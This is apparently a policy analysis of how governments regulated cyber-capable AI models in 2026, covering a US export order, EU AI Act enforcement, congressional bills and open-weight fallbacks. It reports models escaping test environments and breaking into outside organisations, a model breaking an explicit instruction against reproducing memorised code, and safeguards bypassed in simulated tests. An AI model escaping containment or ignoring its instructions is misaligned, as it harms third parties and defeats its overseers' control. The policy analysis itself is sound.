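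Anthropic has since proposed criteria, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. They would rate a bypass by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily somebody could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find out about. The bypass Amazon reported would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right. But that criterion has a flaw that suits developers. As companies' public models get better at hacking, a bypass adds less to existing tools and so scores lower, even when it could do more damage.

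The claim that no faster tool existed is better supported. Officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw the model, without success. The testing framework did not exist yet and was to be voluntary. Congress had not passed a law for stopping dangerous models, and two House members introduced a bill to do so, the AI Kill Switch Act, only in July, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). An ordinary export rule would have taken far longer to issue than a letter.

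The order could have been just as fast but narrower. Two weeks later, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and more than 100 organisations. He could have exempted the staff and the existing Glasswing partners on the first day, which would have let defenders keep using Mythos 5 while Anthropic worked on Fable 5.

Nobody knew on 12 June that the order would last 18 days. Lutnick imposed it "until further notice" and did not say what Anthropic would have to do to get it lifted. Axios reported that losing Mythos 5 had set back the cyber capabilities of American allies. Some early partners kept the older Mythos Preview, which limited the harm. There is no public count of flaws that went unfixed because of the order. But defenders abroad did not get Mythos 5 back when the selected American organisations did, and ENISA had to wait until September.

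The free-speech objection is that a model's answers are information, which Americans may normally exchange with foreigners. The export regulations exempt published software, and the law behind many American sanctions protects "informational materials". Neither exemption clearly applies here. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public but never published the model itself, and the second exemption belongs to a different statute from the one Lutnick cited. A constitutional claim might do better. Courts had to take such claims seriously in the 1990s, when people challenged controls on encryption software. The government would answer that it was restricting a tool for breaking into computers, not anyone's opinions. But most people used Fable 5 for other things, and the order stopped those uses too.

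A short emergency pause for Fable 5 was defensible given what officials seem to have known that Friday. The government has not shown why the pause had to include Mythos 5, or why it had to last more than two weeks when weaker models could do what the Amazon researchers had made Fable 5 do.

### The lawsuit

Anthropic complied with the order, and one of its customers sued. Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company, filed its case in federal court in Washington on 23 June. It asked the judge to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction against enforcing it, according to The Next Web (2026). The company had employees in Canada. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), it said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which was essential to building and running its platform.

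Legion argued that the order went beyond both the 2018 Act and the emergency powers law behind many sanctions, and that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials. Its best argument was probably that using a model remotely is not an export. The case would still have been difficult because Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 Act from the usual court review of government agencies. Legion would have had to show that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

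No court decided any of this, because Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. Its lawyer, Diana Shutzer, discussed the dismissal in a Law360 article noted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). This could easily happen again, because if the government lifts an order within weeks, customers harmed by the order have little reason to keep paying for a lawsuit, and the department keeps its reading of the law.

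### Who chooses the customers

The list attached to the 26 June letter is the clearest example of the government choosing a private company's customers. Organisations on the list could use Mythos 5, but Anthropic would have risked prosecution if it had served a foreign user outside the list without a licence.

OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 the same day to roughly 20 customers, and O'Brien reports that the Trump administration had approved them, though no legal order required the limit. Lori Trahan, a Democrat in the House, complained that officials were deciding "company by company" who got the newest model, with no law or oversight. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), an Axios report, cites a source who said OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline. Fear of a similar order was therefore not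 why OpenAI began cooperating, though it may have made the company more willing to accept limits.

*The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relays a July CNBC report, based on two unnamed people, that the government had gone further and now required Anthropic and OpenAI to get official approval for the partners in Glasswing and Daybreak. The Gold Eagle clearinghouse was to run the process, a job well beyond the scanning and patching that the president had assigned to it. Quartz (2026), citing the same CNBC report, describes the approval process as a plan that the administration was moving towards rather than a system already in place.

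The White House denied it, with an official saying that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies", according to Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control*. That can't fully describe June, when Commerce had a binding list for Mythos 5. It could be true of July, after the order had ended, if the government only gave its opinion on names that the companies proposed.

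Since August the unpublished testing framework has covered the trusted partners. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the list of partners is also secret. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reports that in September companies were eager to get on the list, but there was widespread confusion over who was on it. Anthropic still vets applicants to its Cyber Verification Program, so it seems to make many routine access decisions itself. How often officials have added or removed a name is not public.

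### Whether the government has used export powers again

No second export order against an AI model is publicly known. Because "is-informed" letters are confidential, a narrow order could have gone unnoticed, but people would have noticed if another popular model had been shut down.

The power may influence companies even if BIS sends no more letters. At the July hearing Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked how the government could make the next developer come forward if testing was voluntary. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the president's order. The June order did not punish a refusal to be tested, but Kessler came close to promising a penalty for one. His answer is the best public evidence that the testing scheme is not fully voluntary.

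Kessler also said the June order was based on an evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call, and pointed to CAISI as the part of the department that assesses models. But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's original and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI may have reached that view only after 12 June, or officials may have relied on the NSA instead. Commerce could resolve this by publishing the evaluation with any sensitive details removed.

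## Binding rules in force and proposed

The Commerce Department stopped Fable 5 with a power that Congress created to control exports, and Lutnick's letter applied only to Anthropic. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws for AI developers that apply to every company that fits their definitions, and members of Congress have proposed several more.

A binding rule, unlike a voluntary one, has a legal duty, an authority that can check compliance, and a penalty for noncompliance. The accord that AI companies signed with Trump in September has none of these. Each company promised to hire an outside auditor, but no official can fine a company that doesn't. CISA's patching directive has the first two but no penalty, and many agencies ignored an earlier directive of the same kind.

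Rules also differ in whether they cover training a model, using it internally, releasing it, or responding when something goes wrong. Legislators have mostly written rules about release, but in the summer of 2026, several models broke into other organisations' systems while their developers were still testing them.

### The break-ins during testing

In July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The agent was running on two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). OpenAI had been measuring the models' hacking ability in an internal test that told them to attempt advanced attacks, and they got out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face.

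Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during tests and gained access to three outside organisations. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) lists an incident involving Meta, along with the other two, as a cause of the calls for tougher safeguards.

None of these companies intended to attack anyone. Their containment failed during tests where failure is most dangerous, because testers ask the model to hack and often reduce its safeguards. A law that applies only once a model is released would not have required better containment.

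### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act has the strictest rules now in force for these models. It puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations, and the European Commission can add other models based on their capabilities. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) names cyber offence and loss of control among the risks that developers must address.

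Article 55, which Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* reproduces in part, contains the main duties. The developer must test the model, including by attacking it, and assess and reduce systemic risks from developing, releasing or using it. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the computers it runs on from theft.

A voluntary Code of Practice gives developers one way to meet these duties. The law firm CMS explains in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* that, under the code, a developer must finish a full risk assessment two weeks before it puts a model on the EU market, and may release the model only if the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer judges this itself, and no official has to approve the release. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed the code. Meta did not, but the Act's duties still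 apply to it. Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that companies outside the code can expect more questions from the Commission.

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It acts through its AI Office, and it has three powers, which it would normally use in this order:

1. It can demand documents and information.
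2. If the answers are not enough, or if its panel of independent scientists warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. The developer must give access to the model, and the Commission can ask for the source code.
3. It can request changes. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, these range from complying with a neglected duty to restricting the model's sale, withdrawing it or recalling it.

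A developer that ignores a request under the third power can be fined. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the ceiling at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million ceiling applies to companies with turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with €100 million in sales could be fined up to 15% of its sales. A company with €20 billion in sales could be fined up to €600 million. The official text applies the same 3% ceiling to refusing information or access, although Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1%.

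Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Anthropic had no such protections in June, when American officials gave it 90 minutes to take down two models. But a procedure with these protections takes too long to stop a dangerous model the same day.

If a developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can also make the offer legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which companies often avoid a formal finding against them by promising to change their conduct.

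### A model kept out of Europe

Suppose a Californian developer sells a model only to American customers and blocks users in Europe. A criminal steals an American customer's login and uses the model to break into a hospital in Lyon. The AI Act is meant to prevent this kind of harm, but the Commission may have no power over the developer.

The duties for models apply to companies that place a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), a copy of the law's text, defines placing on the market as first supplying a model commercially for distribution or use in the EU, whether paid or free. The Californian developer has not placed its model on the EU market.

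The Act also covers foreign companies if the output of their AI system is used in the EU. CMS thinks it is unclear whether hacking a European computer with a blocked model would count. An exploit that runs on a French hospital's server is in some sense output used in France, but the developer never meant it to go there. The clause covers AI systems, which are finished products, but the duties on systemic risk fall on the providers of models, so a court might apply the clause without concluding that the developer owed those duties.

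A developer's own use of a model may also bring it under the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model can count as placed on the market if its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Purely internal uses are exempt, but this exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. Putting a system into service for one's own use counts only if the use is in the EU. The rule might therefore apply to a developer whose engineers use the unreleased model in Dublin, but not to one that uses it only in San Francisco.

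Even if the Commission had jurisdiction, its strongest power, withdrawing a model from the market, would be of little use when nobody sells the model there. It could still threaten a fine, which a developer that earns money from other products in Europe would have to take seriously.

In April, Mythos Preview was close to this hard case because Anthropic had not released it to the public and all the named partners were American. CMS thought the Commission could have designated it as a systemic-risk model, but that this was unlikely to achieve much. Mythos 5 is an easier case because it runs on the same underlying model as Fable 5, which Anthropic sells to the public worldwide. Anthropic would therefore struggle to argue that the model is not on the EU market. The gap remains for models that a developer has neither sold nor used in Europe, which will often be its newest and most capable.

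### The exemption for research

The AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development on a model before it reaches the market. Legislators wanted to regulate products without supervising every laboratory experiment. But OpenAI and Anthropic were testing their models when the models broke into other organisations' systems, so lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers those incidents.

The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial outside a laboratory or simulation, run to gather data. Although its model broke into a real company, OpenAI believed the test environment was isolated, so on a strict reading it was not testing in real-world conditions. Oddly, that reading would exempt a developer that let its model escape by accident, but not one that deliberately tried its model on live networks.

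The Commission has two better arguments. First, the exemption covers only work done before a model goes on the market, and one of the models in the Hugging Face break-in was already on sale. Second, Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that stem from a model's development. A company that later sells the model could have breached that duty if it never considered that the model might escape during testing. People familiar with the Commission's inquiry similarly told Bloomberg that the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risks during internal research.

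OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the AI Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. This may help the Commission a little. A company can notify a regulator as a precaution without accepting that the law applies, but it will then find it harder to argue that nobody thought the Act was relevant.

### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

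The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, and most had to answer questions about copyright. Euractiv reports that questions about security went to some developers of the most advanced models, and that Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, would not name them. She wanted to know how these developers stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they watch for misuse after release.

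By mid-October the Commission was looking into the break-ins themselves. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. Virkkunen told the Act's scientific panel on 9 October that the questions to leading developers included whether their models run in environments they can't break out of.

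On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, writes that the investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission had also asked whether the break-ins affected any organisations based in the EU. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

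If the Commission investigates, a binding commitment would probably do more good than a fine. A commitment could set standards for isolating and monitoring future tests, while a fine would punish what happened in July and lead to a long court case about the research exemption. The companies might accept a commitment to avoid that case, but the limits of the exemption would then stay unclear for every other developer.

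### The bills in Congress

The United States has no general federal law on frontier AI. Members of the House introduced two bills on 23 July, days after the Hugging Face break-in became public.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. CISA would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covers. Companies could be fined up to $2 million a day for lacking a working kill switch and up to $20 million a day for disobeying a shutdown order.

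The bill would give the government explicit authority for what it improvised in June with an export letter, and would let officials limit a model for everyone, not only for foreigners. But an official can order a shutdown only after somebody notices the problem and traces it to a developer. In July, the victim announced the attack before the public knew whose models had carried it out. A shutdown order also can't stop copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers.

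The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would regulate developers before an emergency occurs. Its lead sponsors are the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes a system with heavier duties for larger developers. The Act would cover models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the European threshold, and regulators could adjust that limit.

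Large developers would have to publish and follow a plan for handling catastrophic risks, and report safety incidents. The plan would cover how the company protects model weights, responds to incidents and decides whether to release a model. The largest developers would also have to hire independent auditors for ongoing checks. An under secretary at the Commerce Department would write the detailed rules, license the auditors and review incident reports. State attorneys general could also request these reports.

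Much of this resembles the accord the companies signed in September, with the legal duty added. An auditor paid by the developer has a reason to be lenient, as accountants have long had with the companies they audit. Licensing helps because an auditor that overlooks too much could lose the right to audit anyone.

In September, Democratic senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill to create a permanent AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department. The bill would allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*. Other senators are at an earlier stage. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has set out principles for a law. Amy Klobuchar, also a Democrat, has been in talks with Republicans Ted Cruz, the committee's chair, and John Thune, the majority leader.

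One of the main disputes is whether a federal law should replace state laws. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader plan, the Great American AI Act, which includes a three-year bar on state AI laws. Developers would rather follow one set of rules than fifty, and a model served over the internet can be used across state lines. But Commerce would need time to write its rules and license auditors. If the bar took effect before that work was done, developers would have fewer binding duties in the meantime than they have now.

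These bills will lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Their sponsors can reintroduce them, but the committees would have to start over.

### State laws and China's plans

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including major cyberattacks and models that escape human control. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. The act is one of the few laws that cover developers' internal use of their own models, and it requires them to send the state summaries of the risks from that use.

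The law requires a developer to review its own risk assessment before deciding whether to release a model, but it doesn't forbid releasing a dangerous one. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which CMS calls "hardly a major disincentive". The duty to report incidents is also limited mostly to death, injury and catastrophic harm, so OpenAI may not have had to report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, where nobody was physically hurt.

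New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It similarly requires developers to publish safety plans but gives them only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These are small sums for companies that spend billions on a model, although a state lawsuit would also bring bad publicity and force a developer to hand over internal documents.

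China already requires companies to pass a security assessment before they offer many chatbots to the public. On 3 November its economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. If the standards do cover the whole life cycle, they will apply to the development stage, which Europe's law largely exempts. These plans do not yet put any new duty on developers.

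| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Stages it reaches | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with fines possible since August | Release and incidents; development is in dispute | European Commission |
| California's law | In force | Internal use, release and incidents | State attorney general |
| New York's law | Takes effect in January 2027 | Release and incidents | State attorney general |
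| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in the House | Incidents | Department of Homeland Security |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House | Release and incidents | Commerce Department |

### Why a voluntary system may not be enough

The case for binding rules starts from the premise that a developer and a government can make an agreement that suits them both but leaves the risk with people who are not party to it. This has been hard to dispute since July. Hugging Face, for example, had no say in how OpenAI isolated its tests.

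Supporters of binding rules also have to show that developers will take too little care if left alone, and the record is mixed. No law made Anthropic hold back Mythos Preview, and OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their break-ins. But each company loses customers if it spends an extra month on safety while its rivals launch. In its safety report on Mythos Preview, which CMS quotes, Anthropic called it "alarming" that the industry was heading towards superhuman systems without stronger safety mechanisms. This suggests that a leading developer did not trust competition to produce enough safety, although Anthropic might also gain from rules that smaller rivals find expensive.

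Companies can stay out of a voluntary system when taking part would hurt them. In September, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI before launch and faced no known penalty. By contrast, the European Commission could fine a developer 3% of its turnover for refusing a formal request to evaluate a model on the EU market. The AI Act applies even to Meta, which had not signed the EU's code or, by June, an agreement with CAISI.

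The last premise, and the weakest part of the case, is that regulators can improve on what companies do by themselves.

### Speed and expertise

Laws take years to write, but these models improve within months. Legislators finished the AI Act in 2024, when the best models could barely manage beginners' hacking exercises. Enforcement is slow too. More than four months after the Hugging Face break-in, the Commission was still reading the answers to questions it had sent. In that time, OpenAI released two models that could take over AISI's hardest test network.

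Legislators can deal with part of this by setting the duty in law and leaving the details to regulators. The EU and the FRONTIER Act both allow the threshold to change. That flexibility matters because training compute is a poor measure of how well a model can hack. However, companies can calculate training compute in advance, which they can't do with the classified American threshold.

Slow enforcement can still change what companies do. Christoph points to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. No early case led to a fine in the first year, but platforms that had treated the law as a formality began to take it seriously. Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI, quoted in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), expects the first three to six months to "set the tone for years".

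The shortage of experts is harder to fix. The AI Office had 145 staff in July, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget. Its planned body for evaluating models is not due until 2027. The Commission therefore got the legal power to evaluate cyber-capable models before it had the means to do so well.

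Touzet proposes concentrating on the few companies with the most capable models. Regulators can also choose tasks that need less technical judgement. Officials deciding whether a new model is safe to release have to predict what millions of people might do with it, whereas to enforce a three-day deadline for reporting break-ins, they need to know when the company found out and when it told them. Checking whether a test environment was properly isolated takes more skill, but it is ordinary security work that many outside firms can do.

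The evidence from 2026 supports binding duties on containment and incident reporting more strongly than it supports a licence for every release. These duties would have applied to the summer's failures, and they wouldn't delay launches. They wouldn't stop criminals from misusing a well-contained model after release, so regulators still need tests and some power to act on the results.

### Innovation and foreign competition

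Complying with rules takes money and time, and delaying cyber-capable models also affects defenders. If a developer waits a month to release a model that is good at finding flaws, hospitals and software makers go without it for a month. The two-week period in the EU's code is a modest delay, shorter than the 18 days that the American export order kept Fable 5 from everyone.

A developer might also decide that Europe isn't worth the legal risk. European defenders would then lose the model, attackers could still use it from elsewhere, and the Commission would have trouble claiming jurisdiction. ENISA's long wait for Mythos 5 shows what Europe would lose from such a decision, but the American export order caused much of that delay, so the wait isn't evidence that developers are already avoiding Europe.

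The AI Act's alternative maximum fine of €15 million, which could ruin a start-up, is a bigger concern for small companies than thresholds that only very large training runs can reach. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, so it need not impose anything near the maximum.

Opponents of American rules often argue that such rules would let China take the lead. Chinese open-weight models were only months behind on hacking, so American developers could lose much of their lead if rules delayed them for long, but very little if they only had to report incidents or isolate tests. This objection applies less to European rules because they cover every company that sells in the EU, and the first requests for information went to Asian developers as well as American ones. The rules are harder to enforce against a Chinese developer with no European business, which has little reason to pay a fine.

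The Commission also has to consider how Washington will react. Its first two investigations would both be into American companies. When it fined Google €890 million under another law in July, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said the EU would pay "a very big price". A group of researchers and civil-society organisations urged the Commission to use its new powers anyway, arguing that the system's credibility depends on penalties in appropriate cases. If the Commission gives way to American pressure, developers will still have duties under the AI Act and officials will still be able to inspect their models, but developers will have much less reason to fear a fine.

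## What countries without a leading AI developer can do

The EU can fine a developer that breaks its rules, but it can't make an American company supply a model that the American government has told it to withhold. Countries without a leading developer therefore want assured access, meaning a supply that no other state or company can cut off at will.

Access granted today is not assured. Suppose a Danish power company uses an American model to check the software in its substations. If the developer withdraws the model, or a US official orders it to, the company may lose the tool that same day and have no claim under its contract. Its access would be assured if it could continue the checks with a supplier outside American control or with an adequate model stored on a computer in Denmark.

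Assurance is a matter of degree, because governments can break promises and a stored model goes out of date. In August, Woodward and Rogoyski set the standard at "sufficient capability" rather than the best model in the world.

### How a supplier gains power over its friends

In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained how a state gains power when it can control a network hub that other countries depend on. The state can cut other countries off from the hub (the "chokepoint effect") or watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect"). Banks, for example, send most of their international payment instructions through the SWIFT network. When SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012, Iran lost much of its ability to trade.

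Woodward and Rogoyski apply this idea to AI. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run leading models, and the fifty top-ranked models all come from those two countries. In June, customers who used Fable 5 through a large cloud platform lost access too, because the order bound Anthropic and the platforms could not bypass it. The panopticon effect is also possible, because a company that runs a model for a foreign bank handles the bank's code and may see the flaws in it.

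A supplier state can benefit without threatening anyone. As far as anyone knows, the June order wasn't aimed at allies, but the list of approved users two weeks later showed them that Washington could restore access selectively. A government that hopes to be on the next list has a reason to cooperate with the United States on other matters. The United Arab Emirates has already made this kind of bargain, accepting American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for a framework agreement for a huge AI campus.

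Allies have some bargaining power. The Dutch company ASML is the world's leading maker of the machines that print advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips. American developers also earn a growing share of their revenue abroad. This helps allies in a long negotiation, but it wouldn't help the Danish power company on the day it lost access to its model.

### Negotiated guarantees

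President Emmanuel Macron of France warned after the June order that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Some European politicians had raised the problem before the order. In May, when the EU was still asking for Mythos, Schaefer quoted Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French member of the European Parliament, who said that Europe could not claim strategic autonomy if Washington decided which models Europe saw.

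Woodward and Rogoyski want allies to negotiate the kind of standing assurances that countries already use for energy and defence supplies. The supplier state would publish its criteria for restricting a model, consult allies first, exempt their cyber defenders and offer a remedy if it broke the agreement. This would protect allies from sudden restrictions, and from an order that restricts a Canadian hospital in the same way as a Chinese intelligence service. The agreement would cost little money, though the supplier may ask for concessions in return.

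A guarantee of access is most likely to fail in an emergency, when the supplier state is most tempted to ignore it and the ally most needs the model. It also binds only the government that signs it, so a company could still withhold a model on its own. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI in September without any known order to do so.

Deals allies had made by December gave them access, but the publicly known terms mostly cover who may use the models and for what. The EU's planned blueprint is only guidance, so it can't stop a company or a foreign government from withdrawing access. Members of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, have also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme. Chatham House expects such a scheme to increase fears of a security gap between the countries inside it and the rest.

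A second supplier helps when one company refuses access. The EU had access to OpenAI's cyber model while Anthropic was still refusing it Mythos. But both companies are American, and in late June the US government was restricting new models from both. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend using suppliers from different countries, which in practice means one American and one Chinese, plus an open-weight model as a fallback.

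### Control over where models run

Training a leading model is out of reach for nearly every country. A cluster of 100,000 AI processors costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power, and its owner must keep reinvesting to keep up. Isambard-AI, the supercomputer at the centre of Britain's public AI capacity, draws about five megawatts.

Running a model is far cheaper than training one. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a national facility for government and critical infrastructure would cost between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars. It would protect a country against losing access to a foreign service. It would also keep sensitive code at home, which Indian officials wanted in the spring.

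The facility still needs a model to run on it. The developer of a closed model may refuse to hand over its parameters, and the US government has a stronger legal case for blocking their export than for blocking remote use. The processors are mostly American as well, so a country that builds its own data centre to escape American cloud companies may end up depending on American chips instead. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index of national AI programmes in which about 70% of projects had a foreign partner, usually an American one.

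### Open-weight models as a fallback

Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model from a country that has already downloaded it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* adds that users can adapt such a model and keep their data private, and that the developer can't change their copy. Open-weight models can also be cheap to use. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 with an American model of similar ability.

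Whether the fallback is good enough depends on which model a country has. In July AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST reports that the model scored 32% on ExploitBench, the exploit-writing test based on 41 known Chrome flaws. It never reached full code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

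On The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished in one of ten attempts. The strongest closed models finished in six or seven of ten. The closed models again ran without their outer safeguards, and Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this.

A month later the Chinese company Zhipu, also called Z.ai, released GLM-5.3, and the results changed a great deal. Japan's AI Safety Institute tested the model on ExploitBench in October, as 日本時事新聞 reported in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The table compares its results with those from July, which include the average for the leading American models from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The two sets of tests used different settings, so small differences between them mean little.

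| Model | Testers | ExploitBench score | Tasks with full code execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (open) | AISI and CAISI, July | 32% | 0 of 41 |
| Leading American models (closed) | AISI and CAISI, July | 76% | 20 of 41 on average |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | Japan's institute, October | 21% | 0 of 41 |
| GLM-5.3 (open) | Japan's institute, October | 52% | 7 of 41 |

In the Japanese institute's first run, GLM-5.3 scored under 4% because it submitted no code for marking on 32 of the 41 tasks. The score rose to 52% after the institute changed how its software passed the model's earlier reasoning back to it. A country that relied on its own hurried test might have concluded that the model was harmless, or that it was useless as a fallback. CAISI gave GLM-5.3 a higher score, about 61%, but it counted the best of three attempts at each task.

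The test runs Chrome's JavaScript engine without the other protections of a real browser. All 41 flaws are also public, so GLM-5.3 may have seen solutions to some of them in training. Memory may also explain part of the model's success when the security company Irregular tested whether it could spot flaws planted in open-source code. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code the model remembered contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that researchers examined. Defenders need a model that also works on private code it has never seen.

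Irregular also tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks based on real incidents. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result the company had recorded for an open-weight model. It still trails the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, it repeatedly broke an explicit instruction not to reproduce remembered code, so defenders should be careful about running it on a live network.

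In the autumn, a country without access to American models could have used a model that was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at writing exploits, about half a year after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A lot of defensive work, such as sorting through security logs, reviewing code and deciding which patches to install first, doesn't require the newest model. Hugging Face used the weaker GLM-5.2 to investigate a live attack. But an older model won't find every flaw that an attacker with a newer one could find.

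The fallback also takes preparation. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on 64 or more linked processors, which few hospitals or water companies own. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep their own copy of the parameters, buy enough computing power to run them, and regularly practise switching from the American service.

### The same model in an attacker's hands

Attackers can download GLM-5.3 too. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. They accept that defenders can also benefit from the model. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but the government testers also found the model unusually capable.

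Attackers may already be using older open models to do damage. Over a few days in late September and early October, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

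This is a strong reason not to publish such models, but it gives governments little reason to avoid using published ones for defence. Once GLM-5.3 is on the internet, criminals have it whether or not Denmark installs a copy, so refusing to use it would only leave Danish defenders worse off. But a government that pays for a new open-weight model, or urges companies to release one, arms attackers as well as improving its own fallback, and it can't recall the model if it has misjudged the risk.

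### American pressure on the Chinese fallback

The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so an ally that relies on them swaps one foreign supplier for another. In November the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report urging limits on their use in the United States. The chairs compare the models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. They argue that models will be harder to remove, because companies can rename them, adapt them and build them into other products.

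*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of the report's 12 recommendations, including barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and building American open-weight models. These measures would not directly bind a European power company, but a ban on federal contract work could reach foreign firms that sell to the US government. Washington could also ask its allies to adopt similar rules, as it did with Huawei.

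The comparison with Huawei is partly right. A company that builds its products around a Chinese model will find the model expensive to replace, and may have to accept whatever terms the developer sets for the next version. The chairs note that some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. They also warn that ordinary tests may miss hidden differences in how the models behave. But a model running on a country's own computers needs no connection to China, so Beijing can't switch it off. Woodward and Rogoyski make the same distinction between depending on a foreign service and owning a copy that runs at home.

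Beijing could stop the supply of newer models. Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* reports that Beijing was considering limits on overseas access to China's leading models. A country with a stored copy of an older model would still have it, but that copy would fall further behind with each new release elsewhere.

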